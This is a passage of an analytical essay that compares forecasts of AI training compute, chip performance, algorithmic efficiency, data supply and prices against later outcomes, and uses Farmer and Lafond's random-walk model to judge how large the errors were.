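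Progress looks much faster when the comparison includes everything that changed. The best result per chip for DeepSeek-R1 rose 5.7-fold in a year, according to MLCommons figures reported by electrikman.ru. MLCommons attributes this to a combination of new chips, lower-precision numbers and better software. The test was also new at the start of that year, so engineers had had little time to tune for it. Over a longer period, Hardwareluxx reports a 5.58-fold gain between version 4.0 of MLCommons' inference tests, published in March 2024, and version 6.1, published in September 2026. That averages almost exactly 2x a year.

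That is the best independent support for Huang's law, though for a broader version than the one Dally charted. Software accounts for a good part of the gain. In the latest training round, Nvidia's results improved by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware, and AMD's by about 20%, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. Hardwareluxx also warns against reading the rankings as comparisons of chips alone, because servers, networks and software all affect them. Nvidia similarly notes, in footnotes to an earlier set of MLPerf results, that performance per chip is not a primary metric of the tests.

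### Nvidia's reply, and its interest

Nvidia benefits if people believe Huang's law. If performance doubles every year, last year's chips look obsolete and customers have a reason to replace them. The law also reassures investors that Nvidia's progress doesn't depend on the slowing improvement of chip manufacturing, which other companies control. Mims relied on data from Dally, who works for Nvidia, and although the speeds are real, Nvidia chose which ones to put on the same chart.

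The gains are not limited to Nvidia either. In the latest MLPerf training round, 8,192 of Google's TPU7x chips trained DeepSeek-V3 in 1.70 minutes, and the same number of Nvidia's GB300s took 1.53 minutes. Google, using its own chips and software, was only about 10% slower. Any chip designer can use many of the methods in Dally's list, such as numbers with fewer bits and instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers.

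Nvidia responds to like-for-like comparisons by arguing that a single chip is the wrong thing to measure. On its Chinese-language performance page, it says that raw speed is no longer the only core metric. Nvidia (2026) presents Rubin as six chips designed together to form "one AI supercomputer", an approach it calls extreme co-design. The company later added a seventh chip. The argument goes back to 2018, when Huang wanted memory and connections between chips to count towards performance as well.

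Comparisons of single chips leave out important parts of an AI system's performance and power use. Dally estimated that one copy of GPT-4's parameters needs 20 chips, so the connections between those chips affect every answer. An H100 server with eight chips draws 11.3 kilowatts, about twice what the chips themselves use. Hardwareluxx reports that when Nvidia increased the number of Rubin chips from 256 to 1,024, the time to train DeepSeek-V3 fell from 16.12 minutes to 4.14. That is 97% of the ideal fourfold speed-up, and single-chip specifications don't measure this scaling.

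But a system has no fixed unit, and the size of the gain depends heavily on what Nvidia chooses to compare. For Rubin alone, its claims include:

| Claim | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt, as announced at its conference | GB300 | 3x |
| Tokens per megawatt, running Kimi K2 Thinking | GB200 | up to 10x |
| Throughput per watt, running Kimi K3 (not yet confirmed by MLCommons) | GB300 | over 10x |
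| Throughput per megawatt on very large models, with Groq 3 LPX racks added | not stated | up to 35x |
| Throughput when running agents | not stated | 67x |

Each figure may be accurate for the model and response speed that Nvidia selected. A system that must answer each user very quickly can't use all of its arithmetic capacity, so a new design that removes the bottleneck can improve performance by much more than its extra FLOP/s. The gain would be smaller for a customer whose users can accept slower responses. These figures therefore don't give a single annual rate of improvement, and Huang's law is very hard to prove wrong if the workload can change with each generation.

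Nvidia's claim about training is easier to check. It projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model in a fixed time with a quarter as many chips as the GB200 would need, which implies a 4x gain per chip. The projection assumes a model with 10 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens of text and one month of training. CoreWeave's result with DeepSeek-V3, also a mixture-of-experts model, was 2.7x, about two thirds of the projected gain. The gap may narrow, because early software usually improves and the model in the projection, which is about 15 times as large as DeepSeek-V3, may benefit more from Rubin's faster memory and connections.

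## How the errors compare across the cases

The errors in the preceding cases are ratios for training compute, years for text, and a wide range of rates for prices. The table lists the main claims by date, with errors in predicted levels shown as ratios and errors in predicted dates shown as lengths of time.

| Who and when | Statement | Kind | Outcome by late 2026 | Error | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
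| OpenAI, May 2018 | Record training compute had grown 11.5x a year | Description | A larger dataset gave 9.5x for the same years | Small | Only as history |
| Brockman, June 2018 | Growth of 10.8x a year for five years | Forecast | 2.6x a year | About 1,200x too high | Yes |
| Carey, July 2018 | Companies can't afford the trend beyond early 2022 to early 2023 | Upper bound | The trend had already stopped | None, as an upper bound | Yes, but an easy test |
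| Cotra, 2020 | Algorithms improve 1.3x a year | Input to a model | About 3x a year, very uncertain | About 65x too low after five years | Roughly |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | The 3.4-month trend breaks within two to three years | Argument that a trend must end | It had broken years before | Right, but late | Yes, but a weak test |
| Sevilla and colleagues, February 2022 | All systems: 4.3x a year | Description, extended by readers | About 5x a year to July 2025 | 1.7x too low | Yes, if read as a forecast |
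| The same | Very large systems: 2.2x to 2.6x a year | Description, extended by readers | About 5x a year to July 2025 | 12x to 23x too low | Yes, if read as a forecast |
| Villalobos and colleagues, October 2022 | High-quality text runs out in mid-2024 | Conditional projection | Training sets kept growing; the revised date is 2028 | About four years too early, so far | Partly |
| Dally, 2023 | Chip performance doubles every year | Description, with an expectation | 1.9x a year by headline speed, 1.4x at 16 bits | 1.3x or 4x too high | Yes, once the measure is fixed |
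| Epoch AI, May 2024 | Training compute grows 4x to 5x a year | Hedged forecast | On trend to July 2025, then apparently slower | 3x to 7x too high | Roughly |
| *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, 2024 | A $1 billion run by the start of 2027 | Forecast | Perhaps $250 million to $500 million | 7 to 17 months behind | Not before 2027 |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Training sets match the stock of text in 2028 | Conditional projection | Tens of trillions of tokens, out of 300 trillion | Unknown | Not yet |
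| Appenzeller, 2024, and Altman, 2025 | Price at fixed ability falls tenfold a year | Description, read as a forecast | 1.7x a year for old abilities, 31x for the newest | Price about 35x too low at GPT-3's level | Only for a stated level |
| Gartner, March 2026 | Running a large model costs over 90% less by 2030 | Forecast | – | – | Hardly, since costs are private |

Brockman's is the only forecast that was unconditional, covered a fixed period that has ended, and missed by far more than the uncertainty about the outcome. Even a careful forecaster would expect large misses in a series that normally fluctuates widely, so the size of a 1,200-fold miss is not enough to judge the forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) argues that an error in any technology forecast can be judged large or small only relative to the error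 expected.

### The expected size of an error

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out the expected size of forecast errors. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a steady amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose standard deviation is *K*, the volatility. The shocks persist, so a cost that falls unusually far one year starts the next year from that lower level.

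Suppose a forecaster has *m* yearly changes, which takes *m* + 1 years of data. The forecaster averages them to estimate the drift, and extends it *t* years from the latest value. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive each year, and *t* of them add *t* × K² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. An average of *m* changes has a variance of K²/*m*, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by *t*, which adds *t*² × K²/*m*. Together:

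expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

That formula applies when the volatility is known. If the forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same *m* changes, the expected squared error, measured against that estimate, is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The expected squared error doubles with five changes and is infinite with three.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing. At each point in the past, they fitted the drift to the previous five changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years, so shocks build on each other. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well.

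### Brockman's forecast by this measure

The data behind the 2018 compute claim run from 2012 to 2017, which gives five yearly changes. For a forecast five years ahead, *t* and *m* are both 5, so the expected squared error is K² × (5 + 25/5), or 10K². The typical error is the square root of this, or 3.2K in natural logarithms.

The result now depends on the volatility, *K*. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. They fitted this relation with a straight line, K = 0.02 + 0.76r, and a curve, K = 0.51 × r^0.72, where *r* is the yearly rate of improvement in natural logarithms. Brockman's 10.8x a year corresponds to an *r* of 2.38, which gives a *K* of 1.83 from the line or 0.95 from the curve.

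The figures in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, also allow a direct estimate of volatility. If we take the largest system with a published figure in each year, and use Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, the record grew 1.1x, 16x, 3x, 260x and 24x in successive years. Growth was steep on average but extremely uneven, with a volatility of about 2.1.

| Source of the volatility | *K* | Typical error after five years | Brockman's miss ÷ typical error |
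|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through other technologies | 0.95 | 20x | 2.4 |
| Straight line through other technologies | 1.83 | about 320x | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's own series (squared error doubled, because *K* is estimated) | 2.09 | about 11,000x | 0.8 |

Under two of the three volatility assumptions, a 1,200x miss was unremarkable. Under the lowest, a miss that large in either direction would occur in about one in 55 forecasts, or one in 16 after allowing for shocks that build on each other. The main problem was that Brockman gave a single path rather than a range. Even at the lowest volatility, a 95% interval around his forecast would have stretched about 350-fold in each direction.

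An ordinary regression leaves out much of this uncertainty because it assumes that departures from the line are temporary. For the years OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues give an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months for the doubling time. If that trend had continued, the record would have grown by a factor of between about 820 and 2.8 million over the next five years. It grew by a factor of about 125.

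This comparison is probably too favorable to Brockman. The fastest-improving technology Farmer and Lafond studied, DNA sequencing, fell in cost by a factor of 2.3 a year, so both of their fits have to be extrapolated far beyond the data. Training compute also depends partly on spending decisions. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI breakdown of growth since 2018 into 1.7x a year from more chips, 1.5x from longer runs and 1.4x from faster chips. Only faster chips, about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, resemble the technologies in the study. Farmer and Lafond suspected from early work that quantities produced deviate from exponential trends more systematically than costs do, and the compute used in a record training run is more like a quantity produced.

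### The other projections

The same calculation works for other projections that extended a fitted rate. The ranges below use both fits for volatility:

| Projection | Years of changes behind it | Years ahead | Miss | Typical error | Miss ÷ typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, record compute | 5 | 5 | 1,200x | 20x to 320x | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| All systems, doubling every 5.7 months | 9 | 3.75 | 1.7x | 4.6x to 13x | 0.2 to 0.4 |
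| Very large systems, doubling every 8.7 months | 4 | 3.75 | 12x | 3.8x to 7.5x | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, 4.5x a year | 6 | 2.75 | 3x to 7x | 3.9x to 10x | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| Price of GPT-3-level text, tenfold a year | 3 | 2 | 35x | 5.4x to 25x | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Dally, headline chip speed | 10 | 4 | 1.3x | 2.5x to 3.6x | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Dally, measured at 16 bits | 10 | 4 | 4x | 2.5x to 3.6x | 1.1 to 1.5 |

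None of these errors is clearly abnormal. The slow projection from 2022 was off by a factor of only 12, but it did about as badly as Brockman's projection by this measure because slower growth should have been steadier. The price claim was based on three years of data, and if its volatility had to be estimated from those data alone, the expected squared error would be infinite.

The table leaves out two cases because their errors did not come from extending a fitted line. Villalobos and colleagues misjudged how much text existed, and Cotra deliberately chose a slower rate than her sources gave.

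Lafond and colleagues tested whether tying a trend to its cause improves forecasts. For 51 products and technologies, they compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, on the theory that makers learn by making. The two did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. The test also assumed that the forecaster already knew future production. Knowing how much companies would spend on training would similarly have helped a forecaster in 2018, but that spending was the hardest thing to predict.

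### Short series and the weight of the last point

Many of these claims rest on only a few years of data. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they used more history, up to the 16 yearly changes in their longest main test. The two projections from 2022 fit this pattern, as the one based on nine years of data came much closer than the one based on four. Cotra's case fits it worst. Her main source covered seven years, and more years of data on image classifiers would not have helped her predict how fast language models would improve.

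A long series can also average over periods with different causes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through 12 leading models from 2012 to 2026 and gets growth in training compute of 3.5x a year, slower than Epoch AI's 5x for language models since 2020. If the slower rate continued to 2035, training runs would reach about 10^31.4 FLOP. Even when a nine-year forecast is based on 14 years of changes, the typical error is 10x to 42x.

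A random walk forecast depends more on the last point than on any other. The average yearly change is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the values in between don't affect it. The forecast then starts from the last value. When the horizon equals the length of the series, an outlier at the end counts twice, once in the starting level and once in the growth.

AlphaGo Zero used about 24 times as much compute as the previous record on OpenAI's chart, a Google translation system. With AlphaGo Zero as the last point, the method gives 5.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for late 2022. If the translation system had still held the record in late 2017, the method would have given 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 550 times less and only five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a line through all its points, which reduced AlphaGo Zero's effect on the slope, but Brockman's projection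 still started from AlphaGo Zero's level. Nobody could have been sure in 2018 that AlphaGo Zero was an exception.

The date in the text forecast moved because researchers learned to use far more of the web. The trend's endpoint does not explain the change, since the largest dataset of 2022 was not an outlier and datasets later grew faster than projected.

### Trends announced at their steepest

Steep trends attract attention, and several of these claims appeared near the end of an unusually fast period. OpenAI published the 3.4-month doubling time just after the trend stopped. The fastest price falls that Epoch AI found had all happened in the year before its study. Epoch AI also reports that quarterly additions of AI computing power grew roughly 6x a year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since. After three years, quarterly additions would be nearly 14 times as large at the 2023 pace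 as at the later one.

In November 2026, OpenAI provided a possible new case by publishing the log-perplexity (prediction error on unseen text) of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with a bend to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have missed the acceleration, but there is less than a year of data on the faster trend.

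The slow period was not very regular either. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop about as large as the fitted trend's entire fall up to early 2026. thezvi reports Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and a further concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. thezvi doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but says OpenAI admits the test set is small.

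The work on algorithms is the clearest exception. Hernandez and Brown emphasized their longest series, in which the compute needed to train image classifiers halved every 16 months, over steeper ones such as the eightfold saving in one year at Go that OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* also reports. Readers who applied the 16-month rate to language models got a rate that was too slow. The slow compute projection of 2022 is another exception, since it extended a lull. It is more accurate to say that forecasters in both groups expected recent trends to continue, and that steep trends made better headlines.

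Some authors also warn readers when a trend is at its steepest. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on an Epoch AI estimate, the capacity of all AI chips sold to run agents grew 4.6x in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI expected slower growth to follow, because the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips had brought an unusually large gain.

### Outcomes that became secret

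OpenAI could calculate compute for most of the systems in its 2018 analysis from published papers. For recent closed models, outsiders often estimate compute from a remark about cost or a comparison with another model. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on Anthropic's statement that it cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and bases it on guesses about how Anthropic scaled up earlier models.

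The size of the error in Epoch AI's projection for September 2026 depends on which compute estimate it is compared with. The forum essay *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* estimates that a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, the projection was about two to three times too high, compared with three to seven times using the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

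Developers have a commercial reason to withhold such figures. When OpenAI released its perplexity data, it acknowledged that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but it thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Prices and chip speeds fit this pattern worst. Sellers publish both, but people still disagree about the trend because they track prices at different levels of ability or speeds in different number formats. Heffernan cites one series in which 16-bit chip speed doubles every 2.3 years and another, for Nvidia's data-centre chips alone, in which it doubles every 1.43 years. By the same Epoch AI estimate, the capacity that grew 4.6x for running agents grew only 2.6x in peak 8-bit operations. The higher figure also depends on memory and connections between chips, and it measures potential output. When Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3,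 Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the calculated output.

### Which way the forecasts missed

The best-known forecast for compute predicted growth that was too fast, the best-known assumption about algorithms put their progress too low, and the first projected date for running out of good text was too early. Farmer and Lafond's results give little reason to expect such errors to share a direction. Across the technologies they studied, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast, but for horizons up to 11 years they could not distinguish this from chance.

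The direction of the errors needs qualifying in each case. Not all compute forecasts were too fast, since the slow line of 2022 was 12 to 23 times too low by mid-2025. Whether algorithmic forecasts were too slow depends on which later estimate is right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives gains of 2x to 6x a year, all above Cotra's 1.3x, but the widest range from test scores includes 1x, and experiments at very small scale gave 1.3x. The text forecasts by nostalgebraist and by Villalobos and colleagues failed in the same direction and for the same reason, so they hardly count as separate evidence. The 2028 date might still prove about right or too early. The forum essay on model sizes expects the leading model of 2028 to have less than a quarter of the data it needs.

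Forecasters may have made several of these errors by underestimating how people respond to a shortage, but that doesn't explain Brockman's. Developers found more text when good text looked scarce, and spent far more on chips when larger models began to justify the expense. Underestimating such responses would also explain why the slow compute projection and Lohn and Musser's doubts about massive increases in compute failed. Brockman's forecast failed for nearly the opposite reason, because in the years after 2018 companies had the money to continue the trend and chose not to.

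There are too few cases to tell whether the errors lean in one direction. The fourteen rows cover only five inputs, and four of the nine rows with a numerical estimate of error are about record training compute, where the outcomes depend on three models, GPT-4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests comparing independent trend lines and gaining confidence when they agree, but these compute forecasts are not independent. If each input is counted once, only three show a clear direction. Compute grew more slowly than forecast, while algorithms and the supply of text did better than forecast. Three coin tosses would also split two to one three-quarters of the time.

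Choosing famous claims may also exaggerate the errors, because extreme numbers are more likely to become famous. Farmer and Lafond were selective too, dropping 13 of their 66 technologies because they had not clearly improved. But for the remaining 53, they made every forecast the data allowed within their 20-year limit, including the unremarkable ones.
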